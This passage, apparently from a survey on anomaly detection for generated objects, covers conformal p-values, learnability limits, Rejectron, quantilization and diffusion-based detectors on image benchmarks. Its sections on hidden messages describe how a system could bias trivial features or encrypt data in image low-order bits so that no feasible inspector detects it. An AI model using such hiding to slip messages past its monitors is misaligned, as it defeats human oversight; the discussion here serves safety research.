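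p = (1 + number of held-out objects with an anomaly score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose there are 99 held-out screwdrivers and three of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 4/100, and a workshop that flags everything with a p-value of 0.05 or less flags the new screwdriver. If the new screwdriver is an ordinary one from the same source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, however good or bad the score is, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five and being flagged.

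For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't limit how many anomalies are missed. Random scores also give a false-positive rate of 5%, and they catch 5% of the anomalies.

Bates, Candès and colleagues emphasise in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that even the limit on false alarms holds only on average. A workshop has just one set of held-out screwdrivers, which may be unrepresentative. With 99 screwdrivers in the set and a threshold of 0.05, about one workshop in twenty would have a true false-positive rate above 9%. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that are valid for all but a chosen fraction of users, though these catch fewer anomalies.

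They also found that Fisher's test, a classical way to check whether a batch contains any outliers, can raise too many false alarms with these p-values. The test adds up the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that they are independent, but they are slightly correlated because they all depend on the same held-out set. If the batch is three times as large as the held-out set and both are large, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one 20.5% of the time.

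Taylor and colleagues considered conformal methods in 2016 and judged them insufficient for their purposes. The methods assume that new objects come from the same source as the old ones, or make an only slightly weaker assumption, and being right 95% of the time is not enough when a single error could do great harm. A generated screwdriver breaks the assumption even if it is sound, because it came from the generator, not the usual factory, so the 5% limit doesn't apply to sound generated objects either. Statisticians have extended conformal p-values to some cases where the source changes, and *ConfHit* (2026) adapts them to generative design, with a version that gives the calibration examples different weights.

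Measuring how many anomalies a detector misses requires data that contains anomalies, but nobody has to label them. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, call objects from unknown categories "aliens" and observe that no earlier algorithm came with a general guarantee of detecting them. They use a clean collection, an unlabelled mixture, and an upper limit on the share α of aliens in the mixture, which can be enough to work out the detection rate. Suppose α is 10%, and the detector flags 2% of the clean objects and 10.8% of the mixture. Flagged ordinary objects make up 0.9 × 2% = 1.8% of the mixture, so flagged aliens make up the other 9%. Since aliens are 10% of the mixture, the detector catches 90% of them. This figure holds for future aliens only if they resemble those in the mixture, and a search that adapts to the detector would produce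 aliens that don't.

### When detection can be learned at all

Without any anomalies to learn from, a detector can succeed only if the possible anomalies are limited in some way. Fang, Li and colleagues studied which limits are enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), and extended the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). They consider a collection of possible situations, each pairing a distribution of ordinary objects with a distribution of anomalies. The learner sees n ordinary examples and produces a detector. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm has an expected error within some ε(n) of the best achievable error in *every* situation in the collection, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

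If anomalies may overlap with ordinary objects, no algorithm can do this. Suppose ordinary objects are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and half of all test objects are anomalies. If the anomalies are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the best detector flags the lower half. If they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best detector flags the upper half. The training data are the same in both cases, so any algorithm fails in at least one. A feature map can create this kind of overlap, because feature-matched objects land exactly where ordinary ones do.

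Even when overlap is ruled out, Fang and colleagues prove that, for detectors that are fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere, though their theory supports detection when the anomalies differ clearly from the training images in both content and style.

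In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the restriction to particular kinds of detector and let the number of examples vary with the situation instead of requiring one number for all. Detection was still impossible when non-overlap was the only assumption, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many situations, and a point between two training examples may be ordinary in one and anomalous in another.

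A guarantee from examples alone becomes possible if every anomaly is more than some known distance τ from every ordinary object. Garov and Chaudhuri consider every situation that could have produced the training examples and accept an object only if it is not an anomaly in any of them. Given this gap, that means accepting any object within τ of some training example. Such a detector never misses an anomaly, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as examples accumulate. It is also a conservative concept in the sense of the 2016 agenda.

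The difficulty is the number of training examples needed. If ordinary objects fill a box whose sides are ten times τ, covering it takes more than 5^d examples, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is over 95 trillion. Real objects usually fill far less of the space. The gap depends on the features and the measure of distance. Garov and Chaudhuri also obtain positive results without a gap when either distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and the usual benchmarks happen to have properties like these.

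### Generating without being able to judge

In the theory of learning from positive examples, a system that can produce valid new objects may be unable to recognise invalid ones. The basic result is from Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). An adversary picks a target set K from a known list of infinite sets L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, without revealing which. It then shows the generator members of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every member appears eventually. After each one, the generator must produce an object it has not yet seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single generator can do this for every such list.

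Their generator keeps the sets that are still consistent with the examples. A consistent set is critical if it lies inside every other consistent set that comes earlier on the list. At step t, the generator searches the first t sets for the last critical one and outputs an unseen member of it. This works because K eventually becomes critical. Any earlier set that lacks a member of K drops out when that member appears, and the earlier sets that survive all contain K. From then on, the last critical set is either K or a later set that lies inside K, so every output is valid.

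The generator never has to identify which set is K. It may end up producing members of only a small part of K, which matters little to someone who just wants a safe burrito.

Amin Karbasi and colleagues studied the corresponding detector in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). The detector receives the same examples of K and can also examine the set G of everything a generator might produce. It can revise its answer finitely many times, but must eventually settle on whether all of G is valid. They proved that positive examples alone are enough for exactly those lists on which a learner can identify K. Research going back to E. Mark Gold in the 1960s had shown that identification is impossible for many lists.

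A simple example shows the difference between the two tasks. Let K be either all the positive integers or all of them except one. A generator can succeed by producing ever larger unseen numbers, because the missing number can come up only once. Now suppose a detector must judge a generator that might produce any positive integer. This generator is sound if K contains every positive integer and faulty if one is missing. The adversary shows 2, 3, 4 and so on, but holds back 1. The detector must eventually raise a flag, because 1 may be the missing number. The adversary then shows 1 and holds back the next number it has not yet shown, until the detector flags again, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, the adversary shows every positive integer, so the generator is sound, but the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

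The general proof uses a detector to identify K. It gives the detector each set on the list in turn, as if the set were a generator's output. If the detector reports that L₅ is entirely valid, then L₅ lies inside K, and if L₅ also contains every example so far, it is probably K. Any member of K missing from L₅ will eventually appear among the examples and rule L₅ out. A detector that always settles on the right answer would therefore let us identify K.

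Labelled negatives remove the obstacle. If someone goes through every possible object and marks each as valid or invalid, every wrong candidate set eventually contradicts a label, so the first candidate consistent with all the labels so far will eventually be K. The detector can then check more and more of the generator's possible outputs against that set. In the example with integers, the single label "7 is not a member" is enough to settle the question.

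These theorems describe what happens eventually, without specifying how many examples that takes, so they don't predict how a real detector will perform on a real generator. Intuitively, the generator has an advantage in these results because it can choose to produce only objects for which it has good evidence, while a detector has to judge objects that someone else chose.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

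Some guarantees hold even for objects that an adversary chooses, provided the learner may abstain. Li, Littman and Walsh introduced one framework with such guarantees, "Knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, in 2008. As Taylor and colleagues describe it, the learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives a verdict only when all of them agree. Otherwise, a person judges the object, and the learner discards the hypotheses that got it wrong.

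Their example is a parable about an army's image classifier. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the classifier learned to tell sun from cloud. A KWIK learner would keep "the user cares about the type of tank" and "the user cares about brightness" as separate hypotheses, and would ask when shown an American tank in sunshine. With k hypotheses that each give definite answers, it asks at most k − 1 questions, since each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis. This requires no assumption about where the objects come from, so even if a search picks the most deceptive screwdriver it can find, the learner will either judge it correctly or ask.

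All of this depends on one of the hypotheses being correct. If one of them limits a screwdriver's length, the hypotheses disagree about the tiny screwdriver and the learner asks about it. If none limits length, they all agree and the learner confidently accepts it. Taylor and colleagues mention a variant that handles some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules. They also note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple classes, such as small finite sets of hypotheses. They nevertheless suggest defining a conservative concept in a similar way, as the set of objects that are unambiguously positive.

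### Looking at the whole batch before rejecting

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives guarantees for richer classes of rules without needing anyone to answer questions. Its learner receives the unlabelled test objects before choosing which ones to reject.

Let P be the training distribution, Q an arbitrary test distribution, and f the true rule, which belongs to a known class C. The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled ones from Q. It produces a classifier h and a set S of objects on which it will use h. The error is the chance that an object from Q lies in S and h gets it wrong, and the rejection rate is the chance that an object from *P* lies outside S. A learner "PQ-learns" C if, for any P, Q and f in C, the error plus the rejection rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition doesn't limit the rejection rate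 on Q, because if the test objects are nothing like the training objects, rejecting all of them may be right.

Consider a rule that accepts the numbers in some unknown interval. If the training set includes numbers both inside and outside the interval, it determines the answer everywhere except in the two gaps between the outermost accepted numbers and their nearest neighbours outside the interval. A learner that abstains in both gaps makes no errors. The problem is harder when the training set contains no accepted numbers. The interval must then lie between two neighbouring training points, but it could be any two, and abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining almost everywhere. A learner with access to the test batch can instead abstain only in the gaps that contain more than k test objects and answer "no" elsewhere. It makes at most k errors because the interval lies within a single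 gap.

The batch is necessary because any imperfect classifier h gets some object wrong, and an adversary who finds that object can submit it ten thousand times. A learner that fixed S in advance has no defence against this, but one that examines the batch first will detect ten thousand similar objects where training data are scarce.

The algorithm, Rejectron, generalises this to any class C:

1. Fit a classifier h to the labelled training data, and let S contain everything.
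2. Look for another classifier c in C that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test objects as possible.
3. If the disagreement covers more than a share ε of the test batch, remove from S every object on which c and h differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The error is small because the true rule f is one of the candidates for c. If h were still wrong about more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on those objects but agree with it on the training data, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The rejection rate is small because Rejectron never rejects a training object, and a rule from a limited class that accepts all the training objects will also accept most new ones from the same source.

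The VC dimension d measures how limited the class is. It is the largest number of points that the class's rules can divide in every possible way, which is 2 for intervals. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error and the rejection rate are both of order √(d/n), up to logarithms, and that for some classes no learner can do better. With a million training examples and a million test objects, their formula for intervals gives an error of at most 3.1% and a rejection rate of at most 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Ordinary learning, where P and Q are the same, achieves a much smaller error, of order d/n. For large neural networks, whose VC dimension is typically at least in the millions, such bounds guarantee nothing unless the data set is even larger.

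A version of the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm, and can replace any of the test objects after seeing all of them. Rejectron is deterministic, so this adversary can work out exactly which objects it will reject. Even so, the adversary can't get more than a small share of the batch both accepted and misclassified.

A variant, URejectron, doesn't use labels. It looks for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on many test objects, and rejects the objects they disagree on. It works with any classifier that fits the training data, but it may reject objects unnecessarily, and each step requires solving a harder search problem.

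Goldwasser and colleagues tried a simplified form of URejectron on handwritten letters from EMNIST. This version trains one classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects whatever clearly belongs to the test batch. The training data were 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. In one test, half of the batch was capitals. In the other, an adversary found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. At a suitable threshold, the method had low error and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests. SelectiveNet, a leading method that decides what to reject without seeing the batch, had an error rate of 0.81% on the images it accepted in the test with capitals, but 76.78% in the adversarial test. The 24,000 near-copies form unusually dense clusters, so this attack is probably among the easiest to detect for a method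 that examines the batch.

A generator's operators can easily obtain a batch by running it as often as they like. Suppose the training set contains only real screwdrivers, all labeled "yes", so that h accepts everything. Rejectron then looks for rules that accept every real screwdriver and reject many of the generated ones. If a search has settled on tiny screwdrivers, Rejectron can reject them all with the rule "at least 5 cm long", but only if the class C contains such a rule about length.

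The guarantee also allows a small share of errors. At an error rate of 1%, 100 faulty designs in a batch of 10,000 can pass, so a generator can include one bad design among 9,999 good ones and stay within the limit. The method is therefore good at detecting faults that a generator produces often, but much less useful for catching a single bad object.

It may also reject sound designs, for instance because they all use a shade of paint that no real screwdriver has. Goldwasser and colleagues can limit such rejections only where the two distributions are similar. Where Q(x) is at most Λ times P(x), rejected objects make up a share of all test objects that is at most Λ times the rejection rate on P.

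### A budget of bits

The same comparison of densities leads to a guarantee, from Jessica Taylor's post *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, that needs no detector. The post imagines a nanofactory that makes burritos from exact atomic specifications, and a learned distribution b over natural burritos. Printing a specification drawn from b should be about as safe as making a burrito in the usual way. But the factory may be able to print only some specifications, and if every printable burrito contains something dangerous, restricting b to those guarantees a dangerous burrito.

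Taylor measures this risk by how far the distribution f that the system actually uses rises above b. The bits of unnaturalness of f are

N = log₂ max f(x)/b(x),

where the maximum is over all burritos x. If c(x) is the harm that burrito x does, and is never negative, then f(x) ≤ 2^N · b(x) gives

E_f[c] = Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2^N · Σ b(x)c(x) = 2^N · E_b[c].

The expected harm is at most 2^N times that of natural burritos. This bound doesn't require anyone to know what c is or be able to recognise a harmful burrito.

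If the factory can print one natural burrito in 1,024 and draws from those in their natural proportions, then N = 10 and 2^N = 1,024. If one natural burrito in a million is poisonous, at most about one printed burrito in a thousand is, and the fraction reaches that limit when all the poisonous burritos are printable. If one natural burrito in a thousand is poisonous, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

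Unnaturalness adds up over repeated samples. The probability of a sequence of k independent burritos is the product of their probabilities, so the ratio for the sequence can reach (2^N)^k = 2^(kN). At 10 bits each, the ratio can reach about a million for two burritos and about a billion for three. This increase affects harms that arise from the sequence as a whole, but not harms that each burrito does separately. A hundred burritos with the poison rate above still contain at most 0.1 poisonous ones on average.

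In the post's example, f itself contains a dangerous message that someone could reconstruct from many samples. Suppose a burrito has 1,000 trivial yes-or-no features, each a coin toss in nature. A system could encode 1,000 bits of text by raising or lowering each feature's chance of being a yes by 0.35 percentage points. Each burrito would be only about 10 bits unnatural, and none would look odd on its own. Anyone who counted the features across about 180,000 burritos could read the text with about one error per thousand bits.

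Taylor suggests fixing this by measuring the choice of f as well. If the system draws f once from a distribution over possible f's, and that distribution is at most M bits away from a natural one, then the whole sequence is at most M bits unnatural, however long it gets.

The post also acknowledges that any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old ways hardly ever did, so a strict budget could paralyse the system even when the novelty is harmless. It adds that a single burrito could change the course of history, for better or worse. In nature the good and bad effects presumably balance, but a system needs only one bit of unnaturalness to remove every burrito with good effects and keep the rest.

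Quantilization applies the same budget to choosing actions. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper on it gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top share q of some base distribution, such as what human traders do, rather than taking the best action it can find. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the top 1% uses about 6.6 bits and the top 1/1,024 uses 10.

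The post *When to use quantilization* explains that quantilizing achieves the highest expected value of the goal for a given limit on the ratio. The limit caps how much probability each action can receive, so the best policy gives the top action as much as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1. Setting q = 1 gives plain imitation. Taylor and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is still good enough for the task.

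Choosing the best of n samples from b has nearly the same effect, since it makes no object more than n times as likely. This can protect against faults that nobody recorded. Suppose a system photographs 1,024 burritos from an ordinary kitchen and serves the one that scores highest. The 10-bit bound then applies even to toxins that don't show in the photographs, because every candidate was a real burrito from that kitchen, but it would not apply to a burrito assembled to match a photograph.

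### Messages that no practical test can find

A budget of bits is only useful if someone can check that the system keeps to it, and checking from the outputs can be infeasible. The cat pictures, in which one system hides encrypted messages while another inspects the pictures, are an example. A colour picture 32 pixels square has 3,072 lowest-order bits. Suppose the first system fills them with a 1,000-bit message, which it encrypts using 256 random bits.

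Encryption can produce at most 2^1256 of the 2^3072 patterns that are equally likely in ordinary pictures, so the pictures containing its output are at least 1,816 bits unnatural. An inspector with the unlimited computer that Taylor's burrito post assumes could find the match by trying every message with every random choice. But without the private key, no feasible computation can tell the output of a good encryption scheme from random bits, even with more examples, so every practical anomaly score is normal despite the enormous density ratio.

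Taylor and colleagues conclude more broadly from such cases that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, and give plagiarising a novel as another example. With the cat pictures, the inspector can destroy any message in the lowest-order bits without having to detect it, by replacing those bits in every picture with fresh random ones. The cat looks the same afterwards. This works only because the inspector knows that those bits don't matter.

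## Benchmark tests of detectors on unfamiliar inputs

Few of these guarantees are strong enough to be useful for large neural networks, so researchers mostly judge detectors by experiment. In the standard experiment, a network trains on one collection of images, such as CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The experimenter mixes unused CIFAR-10 photographs with images from another collection, such as SVHN, which contains house numbers cropped from street scenes. The experimenter then checks whether the detector gives the house numbers higher scores.

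Most papers report the AUROC and FPR95, but FPR95 has two opposite meanings. *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass, and reports the share of outliers that also pass. *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) sets it so that the detector catches 95% of outliers, and reports the share of ordinary images that it flags. Wang and Xiao's figure is a false-positive rate as defined earlier, while the one in *GOOD* is a miss rate.

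The difficulty depends on how similar the two collections are. OpenOOD, a widely used suite of these tests, divides its outliers into near and far. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the suite's contents. For CIFAR-10, the far outliers are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The near outliers come from Tiny ImageNet and from CIFAR-100, which has photographs of 100 other kinds of object in the same style. For ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 categories, the near outliers come from SSB-hard and NINCO, which consist of objects from related categories.

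### House numbers that looked too probable

A threshold on probability density, or likelihood, can fail badly when the density comes from a deep generative model. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to photographs from CIFAR-10.

One explanation is that the images of house numbers vary less than the training images. Suppose a training image consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an outlier has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. Under the training distribution, the outliers' log density is higher on average by ½ × 3,072 × (1 − 0.64), or about 553. The log density of training images has a standard deviation of only about 39, so practically every outlier has a higher density than practically every training image.

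Another explanation is that likelihood mostly reflects local detail, such as how well each pixel can be predicted from its neighbours, and the subject of the picture contributes little. A smooth image is easy to predict and gets a high likelihood whatever it shows. (A third, based on local intrinsic dimension, comes up in the next section.)

Besides the typicality test, researchers proposed several other fixes. Two of them compare the model's density p with a background density. The likelihood-ratio method gets the background density from a second model trained on corrupted images, and the input-complexity correction gets it from a file compressor. If x compresses to L(x) bits, the corrected score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x), so an image is no longer rated as familiar just because it is simple. WAIC trains several models and lowers an image's likelihood score if the likelihoods they assign to it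 differ.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested most of these on 12 pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. A diffusion model's likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.584, and correcting it for PNG file size gave 0.576. The typicality test and WAIC, applied to an older kind of generator called Glow, both averaged about 0.70. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the typicality test scored 0.714 and WAIC 0.760. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, they scored 0.558 and 0.476, which is close to guessing.

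The typicality test would catch every outlier in the example with standard deviation 0.8, because 553 is about 14 times the normal spread. Its weakness on photographs fits Guth and colleagues' finding that ordinary photographs differ enormously in density. The failure on house numbers also came partly from how images are described, since Le Lan and Dinh proved that changing the description can reorder densities even when the model is perfect.

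### Scores from a classifier

Many detectors use a classifier instead of a density model. For an image x, the classifier computes a number f_c(x) for each category c, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The simplest anomaly score is

1 − max_c e^{f_c(x)} / Σ_k e^{f_k(x)},

which is high when the classifier is unsure. It ignores the overall level of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them changes nothing. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the same 99.95% confidence as logits of 3, −5 and −6, although the second image provides much less evidence for every category.

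The energy score keeps this information:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^{f_k(x)}.

The energy score is about −10 for the first image and −3 for the second, so the second looks stranger. Gao and colleagues describe energy as a negative log density, up to a constant, but this density is implied by the classifier's logits and was not fitted to the images. Any property of an image that doesn't affect the logits therefore has no effect on the energy score.

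Other scores use the classifier's inner activations, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers z from a late layer. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from z to the nearest category's average μ_c, with each direction rescaled by how much the training data vary along it:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within categories. The score treats each category as an elliptical cloud, so it ignores gaps inside the cloud where no training image falls. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about shape. It scales z to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image,

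‖z/‖z‖ − z₍ₖ₎‖,

which ignores how strongly the network responded, because scaling removes the length of z. Both distances also ignore whatever the network discarded before that layer.

Gao and colleagues compared these scores using a classifier trained on 100 ImageNet categories. The outliers were photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (Places and SUN) and close-up textures.

| AUROC against | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
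|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.950 | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.833 | 0.900 |
| Energy | 0.948 | 0.908 | 0.917 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.752 | 0.609 | 0.622 | 0.914 | 0.724 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.956 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| GOOD | 0.976 | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.963 |

Energy and softmax confidence do well on everything except textures, while the Mahalanobis score does well only on textures. Testing on textures alone would therefore favor the Mahalanobis score, even though it misses about 97% of the scenes at a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary images.

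### Training on invented outliers

The detector in the last row of the table trains on outliers as well as ordinary images, an approach called outlier exposure. Its training loss is L = L_class + λ·L_out, where L_class penalizes misclassification, L_out penalizes poor separation of outliers from ordinary images by energy, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Nothing in this training teaches the detector to respond to faults unlike those in its outlier collection. Collecting varied outliers is laborious, so GOOD generates them with a diffusion model.

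GOOD starts from a request for an ordinary image, such as a hen, and adjusts the picture as the diffusion model removes the noise. At each step it estimates the finished picture, computes the classifier's energy for that estimate, and adjusts the picture to raise the energy. A second version raises the nearest-neighbour distance instead. Small adjustments produce hens that look ordinary and add little to the detector's training, while large ones produce pictures that are too easy to tell apart from ordinary hens, so Gao and colleagues mixed 25 combinations of settings. The resulting hens tend to be wrong in features the classifier relies on, such as the comb, feathers and claws.

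With about 23,000 such images, the average miss rate fell from 48.7% to 17.7% at a threshold that passes 95% of ordinary images. Classification accuracy dropped slightly, from 87.6% to 87.2%. However, much of the improvement did not come from the invented images. When Gao and colleagues trained on them but still used energy alone as the score, the miss rate was 30.8% and the AUROC was 0.928, about the same as for earlier methods that invent outliers. The rest came from a new score that combines energy with nearest-neighbour distance, giving the distance a weight of

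w = 1 − exp(−a · KL(q_test ‖ q_ordinary)),

where KL measures how far the distances in the whole test set depart from those of ordinary images, and a is a positive constant. Like Rejectron, the detector therefore needs to see the full batch before it can judge any image in it.

### Rebuilding a noisy image

A diffusion model can act as a detector without any labels. The detector adds noise to an image, asks the model to remove it, and measures the reconstruction error

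s(x) = average of ‖D(x + σε) − x‖²,

where D is the model's denoiser, ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. The hope is that a model trained on ordinary images will be worse at restoring strange ones. The score ignores how difficult an image is to restore in the first place, so a plain wall may have a small error even if the model never saw a wall.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show exactly how this can go wrong. They consider ideal denoisers for the ordinary images and for the outliers, and split the difference in average error into two parts:

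error on outliers − error on ordinary images = B + M.

B is the outliers' restoration error minus that of the ordinary images when each kind of image has its own ideal denoiser. M is the extra error from using the wrong denoiser on the outliers, and it is never negative. If the outliers are easy enough to restore, B is negative and larger in size than M, so the outliers get lower errors than the ordinary images.

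An example in which each object is a single number shows this. Suppose every ordinary object is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the outlier is 0. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, it often hides which value an ordinary object started from, so the denoiser's output is near the middle. The average squared error is about 0.80 for ordinary objects and only 0.17 for the outlier. When the standard deviation is 0.5, the denoiser's output for an ordinary object is usually close to the right value, and the errors become 0.07 and 0.64. The detector therefore ranks the objects correctly at the lower noise level and in the wrong order at the higher one.

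Javid and colleagues found the same reversal with real images. Using reconstruction error alone, models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had AUROCs of 0.148 and 0.122 against SVHN, far worse than guessing. SVHN's house numbers are easy to restore, and M offset at most about half of that advantage. Some reconstruction-based detectors do much better. DDPM-OOD, an earlier one that rates the perceptual quality of the restored images, scored 0.944 and 0.870 on the same two tests.

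### EigenScore

EigenScore asks how uncertain the denoiser is. Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image x_t, and the denoiser's output is their average. Their spread is given by a covariance matrix, which is related to the denoiser by a result from 1961 called Miyasawa's identity:

Cov[x | x_t] = σ² ∇D(x_t).

The right side measures how much the output changes when the noisy image changes slightly. If the restored image changes a great deal, quite different clean images could have produced the noisy one.

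For images with 3,072 numbers, this matrix has more than nine million entries, so EigenScore estimates only its largest eigenvalues, which give the spread along the most uncertain directions. It shifts the noisy image slightly forwards and backwards along a few random directions, runs the denoiser each time, and uses the differences between the outputs as the new directions. After several rounds, the directions converge to those with the largest spread. The anomaly score is the sum of the top three eigenvalues at several noise levels, after standardising each level against training images.

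In the example with −1 and +1, this uncertainty ranks the objects correctly. At the higher noise level it averages 0.83 for the outlier and 0.80 for ordinary objects, because the denoiser's uncertainty is highest near the middle. But the difference is small, and the theory behind EigenScore is weaker than Shoushtari and colleagues suggest. They argue that a denoiser's error must be larger on outliers than on ordinary images. Their proof shows only that its error on outliers is at least as large as that of a denoiser trained on those outliers, in other words, that M is never negative. They also say that every eigenvalue approaches σ² under heavy noise. This cannot be right for ordinary image data, because a very noisy image contains almost no information about the original, so the remaining uncertainty is just the spread of the training images, as Javid and colleagues prove for a broad class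 of distributions.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proofs. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, EigenScore reached an AUROC of 0.884, while the best earlier diffusion detector in the comparison reached 0.618. Its reported average over the 12 pairings was 0.869, against 0.817 for DDPM-OOD. However, Shoushtari and colleagues chose the noise levels separately for each pairing, using validation images that included outliers from the same collection. With one setting for all pairings, the average was 0.834. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CelebA fell from 0.700 to 0.448, so without advance knowledge of the outliers, the detector did slightly worse than guessing on that pairing.

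### DUO

DUO combines reconstruction error with the sensitivity of the denoiser's inner layers. Javid and colleagues argue that later layers can cancel out a response that is still visible in the middle of the network. The detector works as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, then nudge the result forwards and backwards along 32 random directions.
2. Record how the activations of one inner layer change, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of the resulting covariance matrix.
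3. Repeat at three noise levels, and measure the reconstruction error at five.
4. Standardise both results against ordinary images and combine them as S = γ·(reconstruction) + (1 − γ)·(sensitivity).

This takes 3 × 32 × 2 + 5 = 197 runs of the network. DUO chooses its settings without real outliers. It rotates and flips ordinary images, picks the inner layer that best separates the altered copies from the originals, and uses the same copies to set γ. For CIFAR-10, the reconstruction error gets a weight of about 0.21.

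Javid and colleagues give AUROCs for the same 12 pairings, with 500 ordinary images and 500 outliers in each test. They also measured the time per image on one A100 GPU. LMD, one of the rivals, masks part of the image and has the diffusion model fill it in. DiffPath follows the path the model takes as it turns an image into noise.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | Average of 12 | Seconds per image |
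|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 0.821 | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.771 | 190.85 |
| DiffPath | 0.729 | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.944 | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | 0.810 | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.986 | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

DUO is more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore and better on average, but it makes no real progress on the hardest pairings. The two detectors are effectively tied on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because an AUROC near 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.01 with 500 images from each dataset. DUO's CIFAR-100 model has an AUROC of only 0.544 against CelebA. Most of DUO's average gain comes from pairings like CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where reconstruction error is misleading and sensitivity corrects it. Sensitivity alone has an average AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.704 for reconstruction error alone.

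On larger images, a DUO detector trained on human faces distinguished them from animal faces with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.532 for EigenScore.

The paper includes a small mathematical example with feature-matched outliers. Ordinary objects are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and outliers between 2 and 2.5. The feature map returns x for ordinary objects and 2(x − 2) for outliers, so both groups have feature values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A detector that uses only those values can do no better than guess. But the feature value changes twice as fast with x among the outliers, so a detector that measures the rate of change separates the groups perfectly. The earlier argument that no function of φ(x) can tell feature-matched objects apart still holds, because the rate of change is not a function of φ(x). It is effectively another feature, and a search that took it into account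 could try to match it too.

### Near outliers

In the newest results on OpenOOD, detectors still perform much worse on near outliers than on far ones. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that its detector has the best average of those it compares on ImageNet-1K with Swin-T, a transformer image classifier. The detector's FPR95 is 15% on iNaturalist, a set of far outliers, but 42% on NINCO and 70% on SSB-hard, which contain near outliers. Softmax confidence, the oldest method in the comparison, has an FPR95 of 81% on SSB-hard, so years of work have brought only a modest improvement there.

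Detectors that draw on outside knowledge do better on some near outliers. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions from a very large collection, and compares each image with text describing things outside the known categories. Its AUROC is 0.918 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.842 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, where DUO's is 0.657. This is probably because CLIP's training data included captioned images of most of these objects. The comparison is unfair because DUO learns only from unlabelled CIFAR images. Even with CLIP, the AUROC is lower on NINCO (0.842) than on textures (0.967).

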